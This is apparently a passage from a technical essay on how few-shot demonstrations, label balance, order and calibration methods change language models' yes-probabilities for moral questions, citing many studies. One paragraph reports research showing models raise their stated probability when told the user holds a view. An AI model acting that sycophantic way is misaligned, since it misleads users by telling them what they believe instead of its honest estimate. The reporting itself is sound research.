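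Wagner and Abend think it is a category error to call the high numbers a calibration failure, because a model trained to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on that answer, however likely it is to be false. They seem right about the training objective, but their conclusion about the measurements may be too hasty. Someone who treats 0.99 as a 1% risk of error will be misled whatever the objective was. The success of a simple temperature correction also suggests that the probabilities still track correctness to some extent.

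They recommend asking the model to state a probability in its reply. The most accurate reply to "How likely is this?" is the probability itself, so training for accuracy no longer favours 0 or 1. They concede that current models often do this poorly, but cite earlier work in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities.

More recent evidence suggests that strong models state such numbers fairly consistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses many of a model's responses to infer one underlying belief about each case, then tests how well that belief predicts the model's other outputs. One stated probability recovers over 90% of this predictive performance for the best models but much less for weak models, whose inferred beliefs are also less coherently related to what they do. This result shows consistency rather than accuracy, since a model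 could repeat the same mistaken probability in every output. It also concerns probabilities that the model writes out, so it doesn't show whether the probability of "Yes" is an equally good summary.

### Demonstrations as evidence about who is answering

If a base model's yes-probability is a text frequency, then demonstrations should change it, because they change what kind of text the prompt resembles. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Documents usually have a consistent theme. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that picks up the pattern early will predict the rest better. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 put the highest probability on "Polish". On this account,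 the model infers a hidden "concept" (the link from name to nationality) from the two examples and applies it to Curie.

The prediction averages over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt)

For moral questions, which Xie and colleagues did not study, one natural hidden concept is the person answering. There might be two labellers, a strict one who calls acts wrong with a probability of 0.9 and a lenient one who does so with a probability of 0.3. If the prompt gives no clue about which one is answering, each has a probability of 0.5, and the yes-probability for "Is it wrong?" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

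Adding a demonstration in which somebody calls an act wrong changes the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the strict labeller, who is three times as likely as the lenient one to give that answer (0.9 against 0.3). Each further "wrong" multiplies the odds by three. Each "not wrong" divides them by seven, because the lenient labeller is seven times as likely to give that answer (0.7 against 0.1).

| Demonstrations | Odds, strict to lenient | Probability of strict | Yes-probability |
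|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One "wrong" | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two "wrong" | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Three "wrong" | 27 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Three "wrong", one "not wrong" | 27 to 7 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Three demonstrations raise the yes-probability from 0.60 to 0.88 by changing the inferred labeller. They add no facts or arguments about the act in question. Further "wrong" answers cannot raise the probability above 0.90, the strict labeller's rate.

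Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the model's top answer becomes the best one under the concept that generated the examples. They assume that the training text contains this concept and that each example provides enough information about it to outweigh the prompt's unusual format, since ordinary documents don't jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples help, and both the questions and the answers carry information, so a demonstration worded like a catechism could suggest a strict labeller before any answer appears. The theorem covers only which answer is most probable. Reading a yes-probability also requires the probability itself to be accurate, which the theorem doesn't guarantee after three or four examples.

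To accompany the theory, the team trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the text's hidden structure. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation and describes several later versions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to large models and to activation steering, a technique in which researchers directly alter a model's internal activity.

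### Objections to the Bayesian account

The labeller story makes a prediction that can be tested without knowing the model's hidden concepts. If the model writes its own demonstration before it answers, its yes-probability should stay the same on average, because a Bayesian learner gets no new information from examples it makes up. This is called the martingale property. In the example, the model's demonstration has the answer "wrong" with probability 0.60, which raises the yes-probability to 0.75, and "not wrong" with probability 0.40, which lowers it to 0.375. The average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.60, the same as the original yes-probability.

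Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learn from a prompt as a Bayesian learner would. In one experiment, they gave each model 50 outcomes like those of a biased coin and had it generate more. Over 25 new outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100, the models left that range more often. When the prompt contained numbers from a bell curve instead, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the prompt was a series of patients described in words, each with or without a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

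For moral prompts, I would put more weight on the narrower finding that the models were closest to Bayesian behaviour over short sequences, because most few-shot prompts are short.

 

The tests also used artificial data and models that are now old, so while they show that the account is inexact, they don't show how inexact it is for a prompt with four demonstrations about everyday acts.

Order raises a separate difficulty. If each labeller judges every act independently, reordering the demonstrations should not change the yes-probability. But the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained were sensitive to order, and so are large models, as the next section describes. Repetition could also explain the rise in the table. Three demonstrations that end in "Yes" make a strict labeller more probable, but they also put the word "Yes" in the prompt three times, and a tendency to repeat words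 would have a similar effect. A researcher could separate the two explanations by alternating between "Is it wrong?" and "Is it acceptable?", so that the strict verdicts use "yes" and "no" equally often.

### Whether stated beliefs follow Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can also serve as a standard for the probabilities that a model writes out. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability of a claim before and after a piece of evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim were true and if it were false. These answers determine what the updated probability should be. Suppose a model states a 0.60 probability that reading the diary was wrong. It then learns that the friend had asked for privacy, and states that this would have a probability of 0.8 if the act was wrong and 0.4 if it was not. The updated figure should be

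(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

A model that states 0.90 has over-updated by its own standards, and one that states 0.65 has under-updated.

The tests covered moral judgments about short stories, the cultural acceptability of various acts, and predictions of how conversations would end. Across these tasks, the typical gap between the stated and the required probability (the root mean square error) ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.27. An error of 0.20 is large, since it would turn the 0.75 in the example into 0.55 or 0.95.

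Atwell and colleagues were mainly interested in sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. When the prompt said that the user believed the claim, the log-odds rose by between 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. These increases would move a probability of 0.50 to 0.54 and 0.76 respectively. Because an opinion can be legitimate evidence, they also attributed the same belief to a third person. For GPT-4o mini, the third person's belief accounted for 0.32 of the total rise of 0.40. The user's opinion generally increased the error where the model had already over-updated and happened to reduce it where the model had under-updated.

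These results make it hard to treat a model's stated moral probabilities as the output of coherent Bayesian reasoning. They don't refute Xie and colleagues' theory, which is about next-token probabilities. A model could combine evidence about labellers well when predicting the next token and still be poor at writing down four consistent percentages. Most of the models tested were also small or inexpensive.

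### Whether the number is a credence

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines whether researchers are justified in attributing credences to language models. The case for reading the yes-probability as a credence assumes that researchers mean the attribution literally, that models have credences, and that the yes-probability measures them.

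Keeling and Street defend the literal interpretation. The sentence "The model is 70% confident that the film's director was David Fincher" is about a film, not the next word, so it can't simply be shorthand for a token probability. Many researchers also want honest models, not just useful numbers, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. Some authors may still use "confidence" loosely, and those who treat stated probabilities as observable commitments and assume nothing about inner states, as Atwell and colleagues do, make no claim about credences.

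Whether models have credences is less clear. One argument is that credences may explain some of what models can do. For instance, a model may be able to move around a simulated space and describe it correctly because its internal states represent how likely various facts about the space are. There is also some direct evidence. Probes, which are small separate classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, predict whether a sentence is true better than chance. But Keeling and Street point out that a model can carry information about truth without having beliefs. A probe could also succeed if the model's desires correlated strongly enough with the facts. And even a belief-like state might mark sentences only as true or false, without degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street consider credences plausible but the evidence inconclusive.

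Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model might track truth because doing so helps it predict text. They are answering the common objection that a model only predicts text and therefore can't believe anything, which they say confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans keep track of many truths because doing so helps them achieve it. This reply removes one argument against models having beliefs, but whether a particular network has them remains an empirical question.

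They propose four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the result and negating the sentence reverses it. It should be uniform, encoding truth the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the state and seeing whether performance suffers. Existing measurements have often failed to meet these criteria. In their earlier work, a probe with over 80% accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences.

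The yes-probability is an output, so on this view it could at most be evidence of a belief inside the network. Keeling and Street consider what rule could connect the two. They reject one candidate, the formula for the yes-probability, which they call the normalised bridge principle, because words such as "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence.

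This matters less when the answer mass is high, because little probability is left for words like "probably". But a prompt that demands one of two words may produce a high answer mass by suppressing "probably", which hides the problem without solving it.

Keeling and Street's objection about rewording is harder to answer. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" express the same question but can produce different probabilities, and a credence should attach to the claim rather than one of its wordings. Averaging over wordings, as Scherrer and colleagues did, gives a single number, but Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to think the average reveals a credence. Temperature is a smaller problem, and they suggest using the value from training, typically 1, as the non-arbitrary choice.

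Post-training adds a difficulty that better wording can't remove. If reward and the strength of a penalty can move the yes-probability from 0.70 to 0.78 or 0.99, at most one of those figures can equal an unchanged underlying credence. The training could have changed the credence too, but showing that would require evidence from inside the network or from the model's other behaviour, because the yes-probability would look the same either way.

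### Calibration without an agreed answer

Even if a model had credences about right and wrong, checking them would still require a standard. Some philosophers think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, in which case a probability that such a claim is true would not refer to anything. Others think moral claims can be true, but that doesn't tell us the correct answer to a disputed question such as assisted suicide.

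One option is to compare the yes-probability with public opinion. A researcher could take all the questions with a yes-probability near 0.7, ask one randomly chosen person about each, and check whether about 70% say "yes". This is a valid test of calibration, but it treats the yes-probability as a survey forecast. It's also a weak test, because a model would pass if the share of people who say "yes" were 0.5 on half the questions and 0.9 on the other half. A stricter test compares the yes-probability with that share on each question, as a later section does.

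Wagner and Abend object to treating such a match as calibration about the truth. If 10% of people say the Earth is flat, a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give that claim a probability of 10%. They criticise research on annotator disagreement that defines a model as calibrated when it reproduces the proportions of annotators' labels. Treating the match this way is more tempting in ethics, where there is no equivalent of a satellite photograph to show who is right. Still, anyone who thinks past majorities were wrong to approve of slavery already distinguishes the share of people who hold a moral view from the probability that it is correct.

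Another option is to check calibration on clear cases and assume that it carries over to hard ones. The ETHICS dataset would allow the check, since its labels have high agreement. Herrmann and Levinstein's discussion of accuracy shows why the assumption is risky. They exclude contested claims, such as the claim that humans have free will, from tests of accuracy because these claims have no agreed answer. But in any set of settled claims, being true coincides with other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners. A model that tracked only majority opinion would get the clear moral cases right, and its yes-probability for assisted suicide would be an estimate of majority opinion.

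We can check whether probabilities are coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. A model's probabilities that an act is wrong and that it is not wrong should also add up to one, and the model should update them by Bayes' rule when it gets new evidence. Atwell and colleagues adopt this standard because it applies to moral questions, and they say it is not a standard of moral correctness. For example, a model that gave every act of kindness a 0.9 probability of being wrong and a 0.1 probability of not being wrong would meet the first requirement.

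## How examples in the prompt move yes and no

Suppose four demonstrations raise a model's yes-probability for a question from 0.73 to 0.88. This looks like a firmer opinion, but demonstrations can change the output in three quite different ways. They can raise the answer mass, because they make it clear that the reply should be "yes" or "no". They can shift the log-odds of every question by the same amount, which favours one answer whatever the act is. And they can stretch the log-odds, so that the model separates serious acts from trivial ones more sharply. If L₀ is the log-odds without demonstrations and L is the log-odds with them, a simple equation covers the shift and the stretch:

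L = a + bL₀

Here a is the shift and b is the sharpness. Demonstrations that change neither have a = 0 and b = 1. The table uses three invented acts:

| Yes-probability | Trivial act | Disputed act | Serious act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Answer mass rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Shift (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| More sharpness (a = 0, b = 2) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

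When the answer mass rises, the raw probability of "yes" for the serious act triples from 0.22 to 0.66, but the act's yes-probability stays the same. The shift and the extra sharpness both give the serious act a yes-probability of 0.88, so a researcher who tests only that act can't distinguish them. A researcher who also tests the trivial act can, because its yes-probability rises with the shift and falls with the extra sharpness.

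Demonstrations can greatly increase answer mass. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked three small base models to sort short descriptions into dog, cat, bird or fish. Without demonstrations, the correct word had an average probability of at most 0.002, yet accuracy was between 80% and 95%. Eight demonstrations with balanced labels raised that probability to between 0.33 and 0.82, while accuracy stayed about the same, between 78% and 92%. A few demonstrations are often enough. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated that when the prompt included two demonstrations and the answer options, competing synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models.

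### The number of demonstrations

Much of the research on few-shot bias goes back to *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), in which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3 on tasks such as judging film reviews and retrieving facts. Adding demonstrations usually improved accuracy. But on DBPedia, which involves sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, a single demonstration lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the label of its only demonstration. Results also varied widely with the choice of demonstrations, even with 16 in the prompt.

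Adding more demonstrations to a prompt soon stops improving accuracy. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found little gain beyond eight. Models with longer context windows can take in many more, but *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024) cites tests in which Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with fewer than the maximum number of demonstrations on over half the benchmarks.

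The probabilities can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured both at every possible number of demonstrations. One pass through the network gives a prediction at every position in the prompt, so they could use the prediction at the tenth label as a reading with nine demonstrations. On film reviews, the accuracy of Falcon models soon levelled off, while the probability of the correct label kept rising and the entropy kept falling. A yes-probability after 4 demonstrations is therefore not directly comparable with one after 40, even if the model gives the same answers.

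### The balance of labels

Zhao and colleagues put four labelled film reviews in the prompt and counted how often the smallest GPT-3 model predicted "Positive" on a test set that was half positive and half negative. When most of the reviews in the prompt had the same label, the model predicted that label far too often, which they called majority-label bias. The bias also occurred in a test of factual recall with open answers, where 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although one of those four was correct only 24.7% of the time.

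Later models have the same bias to varying degrees. *BiasICL* (2025) tested vision-language models on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The rate at which the models predicted "positive" rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) made the same letter the correct option in all five demonstrations of a multiple-choice test, which changed the accuracy of small models considerably and still affected larger ones. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the bias was weaker in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. In *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025), demonstrations with only one label shifted the answers of most mainstream models, but GPT-3.5-turbo mostly answered "unknown" regardless of the label.

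Liu tested the extreme case, in which all eight demonstrations have the same label. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had to recognise descriptions of dogs after eight demonstrations labelled "cat". Their accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

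This is probably because these models treat the words in the answer position as the full list of permitted answers. When Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", the models assigned between 42% and 67% of the probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to the correct answer. Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, although a Bayesian learner could also infer that the answers come from a list of nonsense words. For a yes-or-no question, a prompt whose demonstrations all end in "Yes" could therefore remove nearly all the probability of "No".

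This may happen even when the network has worked out the right answer. Liu studied a 16-layer Llama model with the logit lens, a technique that converts the activity of an intermediate layer into a prediction. With one-sided demonstrations, the prediction was correct almost 100% of the time around layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. Copying activity from a run with balanced labels into five of the layers restored about 89% of the lost probability. So the final probability can be a poor guide to what the middle layers represent.

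Instruction-tuned models can behave differently from base models, partly because of their chat format. Two of them had the same problem when Liu gave them plain text, but in the usual chat format, the gap between balanced and one-sided prompts shrank to 18 points for a Llama model and reversed for a Qwen model. Results from base models may therefore not predict what a chat product will do.

Demonstrations can also reverse a model's preference. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o inferred from a conversation whether a student was an active or a reflective learner. It leaned towards "reflective" without demonstrations and towards "active" with them. On another pair of styles, demonstrations strengthened its existing preference for "sensing", and it identified 112 of 114 "sensing" learners but none of the 39 "intuitive" ones.

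### Order

The position of each label also affects the model's prediction, even when the labels are balanced. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, three positive reviews followed by one negative review led the smallest GPT-3 model to predict "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. They called this tendency to repeat the most recent labels recency bias. For one set of four reviews, changing only the order moved accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

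Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of two positive and two negative reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Most of the bad orders made a model give one label far too often. No order was good for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Recency bias can't be the whole explanation, since a simple preference for the last label should make the same orders bad for every model.

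Larger models were more stable on easy tasks. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Adding demonstrations did not reliably reduce the variation.

Newer models seem less sensitive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Nano, on 10 sets of demonstrations in 10 orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the set changed. GPT-5 Nano was unusual in being more sensitive to the order (2.3 points) than to the set (2.0). This variation is small next to the 39-point range that Zhao and colleagues found, though the prompts also had at least eight demonstrations instead of four, and the tests left out the largest commercial models.

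Accuracy over 500 test questions can also change much less than the individual answers do, because a prompt that makes "yes" more likely on every question corrects some mistakes and causes others. The order of the examples can still have a strong effect when the prompt is one-sided. In Liu's experiment, placing one correctly labelled dog example at the end of the prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing it at the beginning had no effect.

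### Similarity to the test question

There is less evidence on how much a demonstration's resemblance to the test question matters. Min and colleagues replaced the texts in the demonstrations with random sentences from an unrelated source, keeping the format and the possible labels. In most of their comparisons, this lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Relevant text helps, but we can't tell from this experiment whether a demonstration about reading letters would affect the diary question more than one about theft.

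The variety of the examples also affects accuracy. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a LLaMA model was 95% accurate when prompted with eight different film reviews. When they repeated material from a single review instead, accuracy was 82% or 61%, depending on what they repeated.

Many systems automatically select the demonstrations most similar to the test question, which makes the effect of similarity hard to isolate. Similar questions often have the same answer, so for a question about a diary, the system might select four other invasions of privacy, all labelled "Yes". A higher yes-probability could then come from the similarity of the acts or from the four identical labels. Liu warns that such systems can produce one-sided prompts by accident.

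### Correct, random and reversed labels

Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that the labels in the demonstrations hardly needed to be correct. They tested six language models, each with two scoring methods, on 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. With the standard scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points, which suggests that the models used the demonstrations mainly to identify the possible answers.

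The result depends heavily on what one measures. Kossen and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. On film reviews, random labels lowered the largest Llama 2 model's average log probability of the correct answer by 0.51, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability by 0.60. A probability of 0.95 would fall to 0.57, but the model would still give the right answer, so its accuracy would not change. The correctness of the labels therefore matters much more than Min and colleagues' result suggests for anyone who reads the yes-probability as a degree of confidence.

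The same team showed that a model can learn a new rule from demonstrations. Llama 2 models learned to identify which of two researchers on the team had written a private message, with better than chance accuracy. These messages could not have been in the training text.

Reversing every label is a harder test, because the model has to apply a rule that contradicts its training. Kossen and colleagues found that performance on reversed labels stopped improving before the models had fully adopted the new rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed the reversed labels on about half of the film reviews, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. The paper also emphasizes that no prediction matched both the true label and the reversed one, but matching both is impossible when there are only two labels.

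By contrast, all the models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), including two with little over a billion parameters, learned reversed labels on text-understanding tasks. The number of demonstrations may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* found that a model needed many more demonstrations to reverse its labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. Four demonstrations with unusual verdicts may therefore weaken a model's usual answer without replacing it. A yes-probability near 0.5 could then result from that conflict rather than from a balanced view of the act.

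### Contextual calibration

Models also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of each topic, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between how common a topic's name was on the web and how often the model predicted it, and called this common-token bias. If "yes" and "no" differ in how common they are, a model could similarly favour the more common one.

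Zhao and colleagues argue that majority-label, recency and common-token bias usually combine into a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified only 67% of film reviews correctly because it labeled too many of them positive. Raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 increased accuracy to 94%, because the model already gave most good reviews a higher probability of "Positive" than most bad ones.

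Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates the shift by asking about nothing. It works as follows for a yes-or-no question:

1. Keep the demonstrations as they are, and put a content-free input such as "N/A" where the test case would go.
2. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Suppose they are 0.70 and 0.30.
3. Put the real test case back and read the probabilities again. Suppose they are 0.80 and 0.20.
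4. Divide each probability for the test case by the matching one for the content-free input. This gives 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.143 for "yes" and 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.667 for "no".
5. Divide each result by their total. The corrected yes-probability is 1.143 / (1.143 + 0.667), or about 0.63.

In log-odds, the procedure is one subtraction. Subtracting the content-free input's 0.85 from the test case's 1.39 leaves 0.54, or a probability of 0.63. The score that Holtzman and colleagues proposed uses the same division, but without the demonstrations in the generic prompt. Zhao and colleagues averaged three content-free inputs: "N/A", a "[MASK]" marker and an empty string.

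Their general formula ends with a softmax instead of dividing by the total, as step 5 does. They needed only the most probable label, which is the same either way, but the yes-probability can differ. For 1.143 and 0.667, a softmax gives 0.62, close to the 0.63 from step 5. For a test case with an original yes-probability of 1, a softmax would give 0.81, while step 5 would leave it at 1.

The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points. With eight demonstrations, it took the smallest GPT-3 model from 54.0% to 82.0% on film reviews, while the largest fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%. But demonstrations do more than add a constant shift. Lu and colleagues found that different orders of the demonstrations still gave very different results after the correction, and a gap of 40 points remained in Liu's test with one-sided labels.

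The method assumes the bias is the same for every test case. This is doubtful for moral questions, because demonstrations about broken promises might shift the log-odds more for questions about other promises than for medical dilemmas. Subtracting the same number from both would then correct the promise questions too little or the medical dilemmas too much.

It also assumes that the probability for an empty question should be 0.5, which is reasonable for a set of reviews that is half positive. But people rarely ask "Is it wrong to...?" about an act that nobody would object to, so the right probability for an empty moral question might be higher. If it is 0.6, the corrected value in the example should be 0.72 instead of 0.63. We can't tell from the model's output which starting point is right.

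Contextual calibration may also remove information a researcher wants to keep. After demonstrations from a strict labeller, a Bayesian learner should expect more "yes" answers even for an act it knows nothing about, and the correction would treat that expectation as bias. Whether to use it therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the model's own tendency or predict how the labeller would answer.

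### Later corrections

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the bias from real test questions instead of an empty input such as "N/A". It averages the model's probabilities over a batch of questions and corrects each answer by that average. In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the method outperformed earlier corrections on more than ten language and image tasks.

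Correcting moral judgments by the batch average assumes that yes and no should be equally likely across the batch. If the average yes-probability is 0.70, a question at 0.80 drops to 0.63. That is wrong if the batch consists mainly of thefts and assaults, whose average shouldn't be 0.50. In a batch with an average of 0.50, the same question stays at 0.80, so the corrected judgment depends on which other acts are in the survey.

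Other methods make less rigid assumptions. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) clusters the model's outputs and assigns a label to each cluster. With four demonstrations, this raised BLOOM's average accuracy over nine datasets from 71.7% to 78.5%, while contextual calibration raised it to 75.9%. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024) introduced a method that beat earlier ones by about 6% on 27 datasets. In that paper's tests with arbitrary numbers as labels, contextual calibration did worse than no correction.

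The gains from calibration depend on the task. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023) found that batch calibration made few-shot prompts perform as well as fine-tuned models on two datasets, but not on three others, including one on hate speech. Most of these comparisons measure only whether the final label is right. A correction can put the threshold between yes and no in the right place without making a probability of 0.63 interpretable.

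### Calibration as demonstrations increase

Despite its name, contextual calibration does not aim for calibration in the forecaster's sense. Zhao and colleagues compare it to zeroing a set of scales. Zhang and colleagues studied the statistical kind in LLaMA models, using the probabilities of the answer tokens. They sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

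ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number, and the other two terms are averages within the bin. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points on average. The table has their results for LLaMA 30B on film reviews and on CB, a small test of whether a text supports a statement:

| Demonstrations | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: ECE | CB: accuracy | CB: ECE |
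|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.083 | 50% | 0.069 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.163 | 70% | 0.312 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.139 | 79% | 0.216 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.112 | 81% | 0.192 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.080 | 80% | 0.181 |

One demonstration made the model much more accurate but less well calibrated, and more demonstrations gradually reduced the calibration error. This pattern was common, but when the model sorted news articles by topic, the first demonstration instead cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.261 to 0.043.

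The error can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. With one film review in the prompt, the model was wrong on only 7% of the test reviews, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.07 to the ECE of 0.163. The rest must have come from underconfidence. In such a case, answers with a yes-probability of 0.75 after one demonstration could be right far more than 75% of the time.

Adjusting the temperature worked well in some zero-shot tests but did not solve the problem here. For a Llama 2 model on film reviews, the best temperature method reduced the average ECE only from 0.099 to 0.077. Scaling-binning, a more flexible method that fits a curve and then averages the curve's values within bins, reduced it to 0.010. This method also needs test questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations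 were more accurate than their base models but less well calibrated.

### A design that isolates the effect

To measure how demonstrations change a moral yes-probability, a researcher can build on Li and colleagues' grid of sets and orders. A workable version uses ten random sets of four demonstrations, with two "yes" and two "no" answers in each set. Each set has 24 possible orders, half ending in "yes" and half in "no", so averaging over all of them cancels a simple preference for the last label. Each test question then needs 240 few-shot readings and one zero-shot reading. The researcher records both the answer mass and the log-odds for every reading.

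Comparing the readings over many test questions separates the three effects. The answer mass can be compared directly, and fitting L = a + bL₀ to the log-odds gives the shift a and the sharpness b. The questions should range from trivial acts to serious ones, because sharpness is hard to estimate if their starting log-odds, L₀, are all similar.

The researcher can test whether the model uses the verdicts by swapping every label in a set and running all 24 orders again. The set still has two "yes" and two "no" answers, and each word appears equally often in each position. Any difference between the original and swapped averages must then come from which acts have which labels. Drawing more examples from unrelated topics, with the same labels, would test whether the examples' similarity to the question matters.

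A test of how the number of demonstrations affects the answer has to use a random sample of their orders, because eight demonstrations can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Half the sampled orders should end in "yes" and half in "no". The demonstrations themselves should stay evenly split between "yes" and "no" as their number grows.

The report should include the spread as well as the average. Suppose the diary question has log-odds of 0.69 without demonstrations and an average of 1.10 with them, so the yes-probability rises from 0.67 to 0.75, and the averages of the ten draws have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.40 / √10, or 0.13, and a 95% interval for the rise in log-odds runs from about 0.12 to 0.70. Treating all 240 readings as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is, because the 24 orders of a set contain the same four demonstrations. If the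 standard deviation across orders is 0.50, a single prompt with demonstrations could easily have given a lower yes-probability than the question without them.

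## Few-shot prompts in studies of moral judgment

The experiments in the previous section mostly used film reviews, news articles and similar material. Fewer researchers have put labelled moral judgments in a prompt, and those who did usually recorded accuracy, written verdicts or written scores. None of the studies below reports how the yes-probability of a moral question changes when a few demonstrations are added to the prompt, though one comes close because it calculated a probability for each label.

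### GPT-3 on the ETHICS scenarios

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the commonsense part of ETHICS by putting 32 randomly drawn, labelled scenarios in the prompt before each test scenario. Jiang and colleagues later gave GPT-3 up to 30 examples and compared its answers with those of Delphi, their own trained system. Both studies used the examples to get GPT-3 to reproduce crowdworkers' labels and measured its accuracy, which doesn't show how far the examples moved the probabilities.

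*Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, 2022) tested a newer version of GPT-3 on the short ETHICS scenarios. Its method, SimPrompting, selects demonstrations that resemble the test case. GPT-3 first picks out the important words in the test scenario. A program then draws 64 labelled examples, giving much more weight to those that contain the same words. If the answer is uncertain, the program draws more sets, up to ten in all, and averages the results.

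| Who or what judged the scenarios | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, smallest model | 57.0% |
| Original GPT-3, largest model | 85.8% |
| Newer GPT-3, random labels in the prompt | 80.3% |
| Newer GPT-3, correct labels | 92.5% |
| Human online workers | 93.7% |
| Newer GPT-3 with SimPrompting | 94.5% |

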